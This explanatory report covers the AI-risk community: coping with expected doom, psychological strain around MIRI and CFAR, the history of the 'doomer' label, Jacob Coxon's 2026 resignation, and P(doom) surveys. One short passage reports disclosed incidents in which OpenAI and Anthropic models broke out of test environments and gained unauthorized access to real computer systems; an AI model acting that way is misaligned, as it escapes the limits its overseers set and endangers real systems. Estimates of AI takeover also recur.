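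Bloom's approach to grief is close to acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings instead of fighting them. He thinks people can tolerate almost any emotion, and that struggling against it makes it worse. He considers it legitimate to feel better by changing the world or correcting a false belief, but not by deceiving yourself or filling your time with distractions. He also warns that certainty of doom can be tempting whether or not it is accurate, because someone who has given up hope has less to fear from bad news.

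One commenter thought this resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals to keep a person believing in a high risk for as many hours a day as possible. Bloom recommends a standard treatment for the disorder, exposure and response prevention, to people who can't stop thinking about doom. He would expose them to the frightening thoughts, which he believes they are avoiding. The commenter believed the avoided thought was that the risk is close to zero, and suggested that Bloom spend a few minutes privately imagining that it was.

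Bloom recommends both "sowing", or preparing for future benefits, and "harvesting", or enjoying some now. People need rest and friends to work well, and the pleasures they have had will have been worthwhile even if the future never comes. He asks whether you would burn your last $1,000 if a fire had destroyed the other $999,000 of your million. He thinks a good person keeps trying to prevent disaster, but he sees less reason to sacrifice the present when the work has little hope of succeeding, so in his view a higher estimate of doom can be a reason to work less.

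Members gave one another conflicting advice about working hours in the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post by a member called Valentine. One suggested relaxing more now and sprinting when the end is near. Another worked 50 to 70 hours a week and said he would work about as hard if he expected advanced AI five years sooner or 15 years later. A third warned him about burnout and argued that taking two more weeks off in a 50-week working year would make up for the lost time if it made the other 48 weeks just over 4% more productive. Others doubted that the evidence against long hours was strong enough to outweigh personal experience.

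Valentine also reports hearing members say there is no point in saving for retirement. This follows only from a very high estimate of doom. Suppose savings grow by 5% a year after inflation, so that a dollar becomes $4.32 in 30 years. If *s* is the chance that the saver will be alive to spend it, the expected return on a dollar is

4.32 × *s*.

| Chance of doom before retirement | Expected return on $1 saved |
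|---|---|
| 5% | $4.10 |
| 50% | $2.16 |
| 77% | about $1 |
| 95% | $0.22 |

Someone with a 50% estimate of doom should still save if a dollar would be as useful in retirement as it is now. Even someone at 95% has some reason to save something, because a dollar is worth far more to a retired person who has nothing else. But if superintelligence turns out well, it could make everyone so rich that savings no longer matter.

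Valentine has also heard members ask whether it is ethical to have children who probably won't grow up. Bloom became a parent the year before he wrote his guide, and he doesn't know whether his daughter will reach adolescence. His wife wrote to her that they could at least offer "a house filled with love". People who share his estimate could reasonably decide either way, because they can still disagree about whether a short and happy childhood is worth having.

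### Is the fear really about AI?

Valentine accepts that AI poses a real danger but suspects that the desperate tone of the discussion has another source. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that some members suffered a trauma in infancy, before they had words for it, and may now express that pain by describing the world as horrifying. When others agree that everything is terrible, these members feel heard but not comforted, so they have to make the danger sound worse. A real danger suits this purpose especially well because anyone who asks about the emotion seems to be dismissing the problem.

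Valentine also thinks the community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. In his view, this makes sense when a house is burning, but nobody can stay in a state of emergency for the decades it takes a house to sink into quicksand. He thinks members would do better if they had a future to aim for, just as a toddler gives up a toxic marker more easily when offered a colorful whisk than when only told no.

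He therefore proposed that members pause in January 2028. If the situation still felt basically as it had in mid-2025, always about to become catastrophic, he thought they should consider whether emotional work was more urgent than AI strategy.

Several people replied that 2028 was too early. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would not contradict them. Another pointed out that a delay is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, not about how dangerous it will be. Valentine answered that they had missed his point, which was to ask what members would expect to see if their focus on doom came from distress rather than from the evidence.

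Nobody gave him a very good test of his claim. If forecasts of AI kept proving too early, that would be some evidence of bias, but he admits that this test would be slow and noisy. AI progress has sped up since he wrote, so the situation may not feel "basically" the same by 2028. That wouldn't refute him, because a fear can come from childhood and still be about something real. If he were right about the trauma, that would be a reason to recheck the arguments but wouldn't show that they were wrong.

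### Psychological strain around MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote the best-known account of harm. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she describes a psychotic break in October 2017. She had been taking psychedelics as part of an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once. She came to believe that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and then had months of severe depression. She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had entered psychiatric institutions.

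Taylor connects her illness partly with what was happening at work. She recalls that in 2017 the leaders of both organizations came to expect human-level AI sooner, and MIRI became very secretive. Its managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People also discouraged her from publishing a forecast of when AI would arrive, because open discussion might bring it sooner. She suggests it was no surprise that she came to believe her own thoughts could destroy the world, after more than a year of being encouraged to think a blog post could.

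Taylor doubted that human-level AI was close. If her account is right, the strain came more from colleagues who had higher estimates of doom and treated disagreement as dangerous than from her own estimate.

Her account has limits, some of which she points out. Most people around MIRI and CFAR had no such episode, and some of the people she mentions worked for neither organization, so it is hard to say how responsible either was. She was also writing four years later about a time when she was often paranoid. She still values some of the research she did at MIRI.

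Taylor wrote after a former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area group, had described harm there, and she argued that most of the same things had happened around MIRI and CFAR. Some commenters replied that events at Leverage were much worse, and that she had wrongly treated MIRI and CFAR as having a single culture. Scott Alexander instead attributed her problems to the influence of one of her associates. In her reply to him, *Occupational Infohazards*, she notes that her first post had more than 200 points before his comment and had since fallen to 61, while his comment had reached 382. The votes show that readers believed Alexander, but few of them could know what had caused her illness.

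The discussion resumed in autumn 2025, when Lopez, in *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, accused the community of being blasé about how often its members became psychotic. Anna Salamon of CFAR replied with a list of the 11 manic or psychotic episodes she could easily recall in the wider Bay Area community. Five had involved psychedelics or cannabis, three had not, and she was unsure about the other three, one of which followed an experiment in sleeping very little. She also knew of several suicides.

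Salamon called her list a "convenience sample" and expected she had missed some cases, so it gives only a very rough idea of the rate. If the community had 3,000 members and the episodes occurred over ten years, there was about one episode per 2,700 members each year. If she missed as many as she remembered, the rate was twice that. Nobody in the discussion knew the usual rate for comparable people, so they could not tell whether either figure was high.

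A high rate could also have several causes. One event organizer suggested that people who are willing to question everything may be less stable to begin with. Lopez agreed that this played a part, but said something still triggers each episode, and rationalist ideas often seemed to be involved. She wanted people to learn to stay mentally steady before trying to change their deepest beliefs.

Salamon thought the danger was greatest at the edges of the community, in group houses where many people had no job, and lower among employees of its main organizations. The Zizians, who had cut themselves off from those organizations, fit this pattern. She believed that ordinary commitments help, such as regular sleep or a dog that needs feeding. She also thought that Yudkowsky's early writing had drawn in many people who wanted meaningful work, and that nobody then felt responsible for them. Asterisk's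 *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* similarly blames the Sequences for seeming to promise that people who learned to think better could solve all their problems and help shape humanity's future.

### What a comparison would need

Nobody seems to have measured how common these ways of coping are, or compared the most pessimistic members with everyone else. The people who write guides to coping with doom are probably unusual, because someone who copes by gardening and not thinking about AI has little reason to post about it. The census figure for Solstice attendance doesn't by itself show whether pessimists were more likely to go.

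Solstice attendance might distinguish pessimists from other members if, for example, 60% of pessimists and 10% of the others attended, but not if the figures were 30% and 29%. Even a large gap could come from where people live, because Berkeley has both a large Solstice and many people who work on AI risk. A fair comparison would therefore be between pessimists and optimists in the same city. It would also have to cover savings, children and working hours, and the pessimists' own advice on these gives little reason to expect them all to behave alike.

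## How "doomer" became a public label

People used "doomer" in discussions of oil, the climate and general despair for years before they applied it to AI. Since 2023 it has become a common label for anyone who warns that AI could cause extinction, including many people with little connection to LessWrong.

### From peak oil to AI

Early doomers worried about peak oil, the point at which world oil production would begin to fall. In the 2000s they discussed the collapse they expected on internet forums, and many prepared for it. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, advised readers to adapt their homes and consider not having children.

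In September 2018, users of the anonymous message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying". The word spread further in 2019, when the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that people should stop pretending they could avert a climate catastrophe. Noahpinion's *Don't be a doomer* describes a "doomer" subculture online, much of it concerned with Covid. Its first example is the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who had said teenagers were unhappy because they could see that the world was a "hellscape".

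By early 2023, members of the rationalist community were using "doomer" about AI. On March 14, Scott Alexander published an essay called "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)". The title makes sense only to readers who already know the word, so its AI meaning must be at least slightly older. Alexander put the chance of doom at about a third, which he thought made him less of a doomer than some of his friends. Three years later, headline writers used the word for people who gave much lower estimates.

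The word caught on partly because the people it described had no good name for themselves. They had called their field "AI safety", but companies and researchers came to use that phrase for many other problems, such as biased decisions and offensive chatbots. Yudkowsky proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which clearly excluded those problems but was too awkward to catch on. One defender of "doomer" said he would gladly switch if the doomers agreed on a name and used it themselves. He thought "AI pessimist" was reasonable, but warned that other groups might take it over as they had "AI safety". *Some reasons to not say doomer* argues that the word makes people think less clearly, but concedes that it had already become common.

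### Investors, journalists and politicians

In 2023 a movement called effective accelerationism, whose name plays on effective altruism, was urging companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Its supporters called their critics "doomers" or "decels". That June the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November, many journalists described a battle between doomers and accelerationists, although the board's stated complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong.

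By 2026 people were using "doomer" for a broad political coalition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used the phrase "doomer influencers" in the web address of an article about safety groups that pay online creators. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects. But some of the videos only showed how fast AI was improving or how oddly existing systems behaved. The groups' new allies also included labor unions and a conservative think tank that did not necessarily share the movement's worst fears.

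The label could also carry an accusation of violence. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blames the movement for two attacks in one weekend on Altman's home in San Francisco, in which nobody was hurt. A warning of extinction could plausibly move an unstable person to violence, so people who give such warnings have reason to condemn attacks, as Yudkowsky had done in 2023. But any sufficiently frightening warning could have this effect, including an accurate one.

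### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use a broader label, "TESCREAL", that covers accelerationists as well as doomers. They proposed it in 2023 and explained it at length in a paper in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space. Longtermists give great moral weight to the people who may live in the distant future.

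Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies overlap, share founders and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They say believers use the prospect of utopia or extinction to justify building dangerous systems, while ignoring the harm AI already does to minorities and the environment. On this view, doomers and accelerationists belong to the same movement, because both think superintelligence will decide humanity's future.

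The history partly supports them. Yudkowsky started out among Extropians and Singularitarians, and many rationalists became effective altruists. But Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, while Andreessen wants companies to build advanced AI quickly, so knowing that both belong to the "bundle" would not help a legislator predict which of them would support a bill.

Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, criticized Gebru and Torres for treating such different philosophies as a single movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, although he was supposedly allied with them. Many effective altruists work mainly on global poverty and were astonished to be accused of belonging to a eugenics conspiracy. Torres still holds to the idea, and in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) describes founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hopes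 to influence progressives newly elected to Congress.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of its general abilities from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, he also warned that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was a "marketing stunt".

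The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had earlier defended a version of the counting argument, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence.

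Coxon was talking about the end of the decade and Hubinger about the next ten years, though people often conflated their statements. If Hubinger's 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, only about a third of it would fall before 2030. He may well expect the risk to be concentrated in certain years, but his figure alone does not support Coxon's date.

Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei called for slower development that month but did not stop building.

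Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports more than 110 million views of Coxon's post within about a day, and paddo reports 169 million by September 13. X can count the same person more than once, so fewer people may have read it. Even so, the post reached a far larger audience than earlier warnings. For comparison, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026.

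Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than they did. By September most Americans opposed building data centers quickly, so the public was more receptive to a warning about AI companies. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated, whether or not it is true. If so, the number of views shows that people were ready to listen but is not evidence about the risk.

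Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that some security experts thought the known incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic. In those incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer, both companies' models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

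Headlines about Jacob Coxon used "doomer" and similar labels. Lichtenberg's called the episode an "AI doomer moment", Gizmodo published *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, and The Information published *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Taylor Lorenz, once an example of a doomer herself, dismissed Coxon's warning as "sanctimonious doomer posting".

Coxon answered in a TIME interview, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), which the newspaper The Bhutanese reprinted. He called the word "kind of insane", since the heads of the AI companies had said much the same in public. Altman and Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Coxon also described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among colleagues who thought the race might end in disaster but kept their heads down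 and worked, which made them closer than he was to the doomer of the 4chan cartoon.

### Who was behind it?

Others suspected a campaign. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, calls Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who had made up his mind before he joined the companies and chose his moment to speak. Goertzel, who also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, is one of the few actual cosmists in the TESCREAL bundle, which also includes the effective altruists he was attacking.

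Goertzel's evidence is that Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that had reportedly taken effective altruist money. He adds that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and the main funder of effective altruism, gave Coxon a $20,159 scholarship in 2022, though he admits that the exact figure is "online gossip".

Coxon does seem to have been interested in AI risk for a long time. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) reports that he came across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school. But a former colleague described him to *The Wall Street Journal* as a "normal researcher", and a scholarship does not show that anyone directed him. He also spent three years making models more capable, which seems inconsistent with serving a movement that wants to slow their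 development, although some effective altruists advise people to influence AI companies from inside.

If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, the resignation is weaker evidence that the company's work is frightening, because a researcher who was already afraid might have resigned whatever he saw. Hubinger's agreement does not fully solve this problem, since he worked at MIRI before Anthropic and has long been part of the same intellectual circles. Coxon's and Hubinger's descriptions of the companies could still be true.

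*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes a broader theory from the researcher Parker Thayer. Thayer found that "AI doomers'" accounts had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes, and traced their funding to networks backed by Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both investors in Anthropic. He saw this as the start of a sophisticated operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, agreed that someone had long been preparing a "psy op".

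Friends and allies share one another's posts, so the early support is weak evidence of a plot. The claim of a financial motive is also confused. Established companies might profit from rules that keep out smaller competitors, but Anthropic's investors would hardly profit from Sanders's ban on the technology the company is trying to build. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity when he left, so he did not stand to gain from a higher share price.

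The media company Pirate Wires made a more specific claim in a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Its unnamed sources said that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with any outside organization. One source said the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. Hiring a publicist after a post goes viral would be unremarkable, apart from the denial. Advance bookings would suggest that the firm knew about the announcement beforehand, but only one anonymous source reported them.

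### Is the community a cult?

Andreessen called the AI risk movement a cult in 2023, and the charge returned during the attacks on Coxon. In *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, Gyges (2026) claims that everyone else in AI safety is in effect a smokescreen for a core group around Yudkowsky. Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who said Yudkowsky's circle was deep in a "sex cult" and then called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century".

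A cult is usually understood as a group that allows nobody to contradict its leader, isolates its members and punishes them for leaving. The wider rationalist community does not fit this description well. Christiano, Pope and Hanson built much of their reputations in it by disagreeing with Yudkowsky, and most people who answer its census never attend a meetup. Yudkowsky also warned in a 2007 essay, "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", that groups slide toward blind loyalty unless their members keep resisting it.

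That warning did not protect everyone. The Zizians cut themselves off from outsiders, and former members of Leverage Research described serious psychological harm there. Even in less extreme groups, someone whose job, home and partner all come from one small network may find it very hard to leave. Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese version of Duncan's essay, summarizes his complaint that sexual relationships and power overlap so much that people can't easily refuse without risking all their friendships. This would be a serious abuse wherever it happened, but open relationships between consenting adults are not evidence of it, and showing that it is common would take testimony from many parts of the community.

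These claims about how people behave have little bearing on whether a superintelligence would be safe. If members would say they fear AI whatever the evidence, because their friends expect it, then by Bayes' rule their saying so should not change anyone's mind. But outsiders can check the members' arguments for themselves. Geoffrey Hinton's similar fear did not come from the community, and the companies' reports of models escaping from tests would be just as worrying however rationalists had behaved.

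The members' conduct matters more when the public has to take their word on questions such as whether a company's unreleased model is safe. According to Huxiu, Duncan accepts that Coxon may be sincere, but objects that the people who evaluate AI and the people who build it belong to the same circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. He wants evaluators to declare their conflicts of interest and outsiders to repeat their tests. Those precautions would be sensible even if the community were not especially cultish.

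## What surveys show about members' estimates

Surveys of rationalists and AI safety researchers show a wide range of estimates of the probability that AI will end in disaster, or P(doom), with many answers between 10% and 65%. The word "doomer" obscures this range by suggesting that people either expect disaster or don't. However, the survey organizers asked different questions, and a person's P(doom) can change a great deal depending on the question.

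### Why two figures may not be comparable

In 2023 Christiano gave about a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The larger figure includes takeover, so just over half of it comes from other disasters, such as a terrible war. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists only the 46%, which puts Christiano close to Karnofsky at 50%, whereas the 22% would have put him close to Yoshua Bengio at 20%.

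The researcher Buck Shlegeris gives about a 35% chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about one takeover in four would lead to human extinction, and Shlegeris mostly agrees. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction. Shlegeris could therefore give his P(doom) as either 35% or 9%, depending on whether "doom" means takeover or extinction.

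Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Isaac King notes in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that some people mean the risk over the next five or ten years, while others mean the next century or two. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the risk at any time in the future. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over ten years and 53% over 75 years.

Some people also include disasters unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease. Others leave out the possibility that people will act to prevent the disaster. MIRI's figure of more than 90%, for instance, assumes that governments do not intervene. If someone accepted 90% on that assumption but saw a 30% chance of a worldwide halt that would cut the risk to 10%, their overall estimate would be 66%.

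One commenter on King's post imagines how different definitions of "doom" could mislead two people. Alice says her P(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose control of its future. Bob says his is 5%, because he means extinction. He considers loss of control 95% likely but accepts it for the sake of progress. They disagree about whether losing control would be bad, but their estimates make them seem to disagree about what will happen.

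### Should people stop using the term?

King thinks campaigners should warn the public about AI without relying on personal probabilities, as others did with climate change and nuclear war. He finds that supporters of faster AI development dismiss the numbers as made up. He also finds that most people are not used to putting probabilities on such events, which makes an already strange claim easier to reject. With people who are comfortable with probability, he would state exactly which event an estimate refers to.

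He also complains that a high P(doom) has become a way to show that you belong. This makes "doomers" look like a single group, so opponents can dismiss them all as soon as one argues badly. A commenter replied that believing AI might kill everyone sets people apart far more than the term "P(doom)" does. That seems right, so dropping the term would probably improve clarity more than the community's reputation.

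Yudkowsky dislikes the question as well, although some members had assumed he invented it. In 2025 he suggested instead asking people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. He had advised in 2008 against turning non-numerical reasoning into a numerical probability.

Members objected that Yudkowsky's replacement question doesn't specify who would carry out the policy or how much risk could remain if extinction is to count as "prevented". One member also thought the habit of asking for P(doom) followed naturally from "Death With Dignity", which measured progress by the log odds of survival, a figure nobody can calculate without a probability. Answers to Yudkowsky's question would reveal more about how someone thinks AI works, but anyone choosing between two projects still needs a rough idea of how much each would reduce the risk.

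### What members and safety researchers answered

The closest things to a survey of members' P(doom) are the LessWrong census, a February 2026 poll of AI safety leaders, and a 2021 poll by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. The table gives their results, newest first.

| Survey | Answers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
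| LessWrong census, 2024 | 236 | A catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100 | 30% | 39% |
| LessWrong census, 2023 | 493 | The same | 35% | 42% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | About 40% |

The 59 safety leaders were going to a conference on existential risk and let the organizers publish their answers. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%. Another cluster gave 50% or more, including nine people who gave at least 70%. People who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected dates could account for only about 6% of the variation.

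The median of 25% is not an estimate of the particular disaster that Yudkowsky fears, because the organizers did not ask specifically about AI. One respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose control. Nearly three quarters of respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, while on average the group leaned slightly toward spending less on the risk of misaligned AI.

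The census question is an even less direct measure. It covers any cause of death, including pandemics and war, but excludes an AI takeover that leaves most people alive. The census respondents are also a broader group, as only 24% in 2024 considered themselves members of the AI alignment community and another 29% said "sorta".

The 2023 question was titled "P(Global catastrophic risk)" but asked for the chance that humanity would *avoid* a catastrophe, so the figures in the table are 100% minus the published ones. A respondent warned that it would be easy to answer the wrong way round. If everyone thought the risk was 10% and a quarter of them made that mistake, the average would appear to be 30%. The organizer, Screwtape, labeled the 2024 result "fixed", and it is probably more reliable. The middle half of the 2024 answers ran from 10% to about 65%.

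The newest census closed in January 2026. Screwtape meant to publish an analysis of it that month, but LessWrong's list of surveys still had no results from it in June.

Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) covers people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centers, along with some who had recently left OpenAI. He sent the survey to about 117 people, and 38% replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%.

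Individual answers ranged from about 2% on both questions to 98% on one and 96% on the other. Some people gave very different answers to the two questions. One respondent thought there was a 20% chance that too little technical research would ruin the future, but a 90% chance that AI systems would fail to do what people intended, because preventing that would take much more than technical research. Another answered 50% to the question about AI systems but said a narrower reading would lower this to about 15%. Part of the spread therefore comes from how people understood the questions.

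### Who answers, and what they feel able to say

About half of Bensinger's respondents answered 30% or more to the question about AI systems. Another 73 people he contacted didn't reply, and if they had, the share could have been anywhere from 19% to 81%. MIRI's researchers, whose estimates were among the highest, made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they were slightly overrepresented but too few to explain the median.

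A more basic problem is that people who think AI is safe have little reason to work on making it safer. Suppose 10% of all AI researchers put the risk at 25% or higher, and that these people are nine times as likely as the others to go into safety. Half of safety researchers would then put the risk that high, even if none of them had changed their mind after joining the field. Studying the subject could also give people good reasons to raise their estimates.

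After the 2026 poll's organizers published its results online, one critic commented that they had invited people partly for their shared views and asked them to read memos by prominent members of the same circle before polling them. The critic added that the organizers then presented the answers as what the field's leaders agree on. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, which weakens the complaint about the memos but not the one about invitations. Another commenter thought the poll should be judged mainly by whether the organizers had invited the strongest critics from each school of thought, such as Yudkowsky for MIRI.

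Social pressure could push answers in either direction. Bensinger warned that people might have given higher numbers because they knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. He removed names before publishing the answers, but he had seen the names himself. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a copy of his post on another forum, was puzzled that the estimates were higher than in a similar 2020 survey, and thought something about Bensinger's survey might have encouraged high answers.

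But in the same discussion, a researcher who took part in the 2020 survey recalls the opposite pressure, feeling uneasy about giving their true probabilities in case these made them or the community look weird. The researcher gave them anyway, but other respondents may not have. If so, the 2020 results were too low, and some of the difference between the surveys came from people becoming more willing to say what they thought. Nobody has shown which pressure was stronger. Asking the same people twice, once anonymously and once in front of their colleagues, would be one way to find out.

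### How other AI researchers compare

The best comparison comes from a survey of AI researchers in general. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked 1,321 of them for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. When they asked about the next 100 years instead, the mean was 14.4%.

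Many researchers took the risk more seriously than the median suggests. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. More than three quarters of the safety leaders did so in 2026. The two groups' estimates therefore overlap a great deal, even though the leaders' median is five times as high.

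Only about 15% of the researchers contacted for the 2023 survey replied. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that people who were not worried about AI had ignored the invitation, which would make the results too high. Grace and her colleagues tried to reduce this bias and checked for it, but could not know the opinions of people who never answered. The figures are also three years old. AI Impacts promised in its October 2025 *FAQ* to publish results from a 2024 edition.

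Members of the public who choose to attend an event about AI risk can be more pessimistic than either group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among the audience before the event. The event's organizers adapted the 2023 question but added that AI development would continue "unimpeded", which probably raised the estimates. The result is still a good reason not to treat a high estimate as a sign that someone belongs to the rationalist community.

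### Two camps or a range?

Half of the answers to the 2024 census lay between 10% and 65%, and half of the safety leaders' answers lay between 14% and 50%. Neither result fits a division into skeptics with estimates near zero and believers with estimates near certainty, because few answers would then lie in between.

The leaders' second cluster, at 50% and above, is weak evidence for a separate camp. With only 59 answers, a small peak could appear by chance, and people tend to choose round numbers such as 50%. Grouping answers into ranges can also create peaks, as a LessWrong commenter noted about a poll in which the lowest and highest ranges of P(doom) were the most popular. The commenter suggested looking at the log odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and thought a single bell curve could explain the results.

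Suppose the natural logarithms of people's odds follow a bell curve centered on −2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%, with a standard deviation of 5. Grouping their answers gives these shares:

| P(doom) | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 34% |
| 1% to 10% | 19% |
| 10% to 50% | 17% |
| Above 50% | 31% |

The bell curve has only one peak, though the large outer groups make it look like there are two camps. Those groups are large because each includes everyone on one side of the curve, however extreme their view. Estimates outside the community can vary at least this widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament for specialists and people with strong forecasting records, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero.

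People could still form camps over how they think about AI, even if their probability estimates don't fall into separate groups. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a survey in which Severin Field found that 111 AI experts fell into two groups. One group saw AI mainly as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it mainly as an agent that people may be unable to control. This division resembles Karnofsky's old argument with Yudkowsky, but which view someone holds doesn't determine their P(doom). Someone who thinks of AI as an agent could give a low estimate because they expect alignment to succeed, and someone who thinks of it as a tool could give a high one because they fear what people will do with it.

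## Tests for who counts as a doomer

Ruby Bloom, who has also written two guides to confronting doom, once published a LessWrong post against the word "doomer". When he started writing, he thought it meant someone with a P(doom) above about 80%. He then asked a few people at a party and heard three definitions:

- someone whose P(doom) is about 80% or higher;
- someone who thinks AI is a big problem worth worrying about, even if their P(doom) is only 5%;
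- a member of the circle of researchers around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Hubinger.

The party guests were a small sample, but they came from Bloom's own circle and still disagreed. A safety leader with the typical estimate in the 2026 poll, 25%, counts as a doomer if being worried is enough, but not if the cutoff is 80%.

### Belief or identity?

Bloom's main objection was that the word turns a belief into an identity. He quoted the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that people can't have a useful argument about anything that is part of their identity. Someone who has become "a doomer" has friends who expect them to stay one, which makes it harder to change their position than if they had only said "I think doom is likely, given the evidence I've seen."

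Bloom argued that once people sort themselves into doomers and non-doomers, they start discussing each other instead of the evidence, and that a person is easier to dismiss than an argument. He admitted adding to the pressure by showing surprise when someone gave a P(doom) he hadn't expected.

He was less worried about "rationalist", because people chose that name for themselves and it describes a membership that doesn't change quickly. A person's P(doom) can change quickly. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* follows an article its writer had published about a year earlier, when the figure was 3.38%, so the writer's odds of doom had risen sixfold.

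One commenter on Bloom's post thought social media made people tribal and that changing a single word would have almost no effect. Another said Bloom was addressing the wrong audience, since the people who used "doomer" as an insult were on Twitter. Oliver Habryka replied that people at Open Philanthropy and at Constellation, a Berkeley workspace for AI safety researchers, often used it too. He said they were usually trying to refer to a real set of views and meant no insult. His reply also counts against the view of a commenter who called the word a slur and advised treating anyone who used it as unserious.

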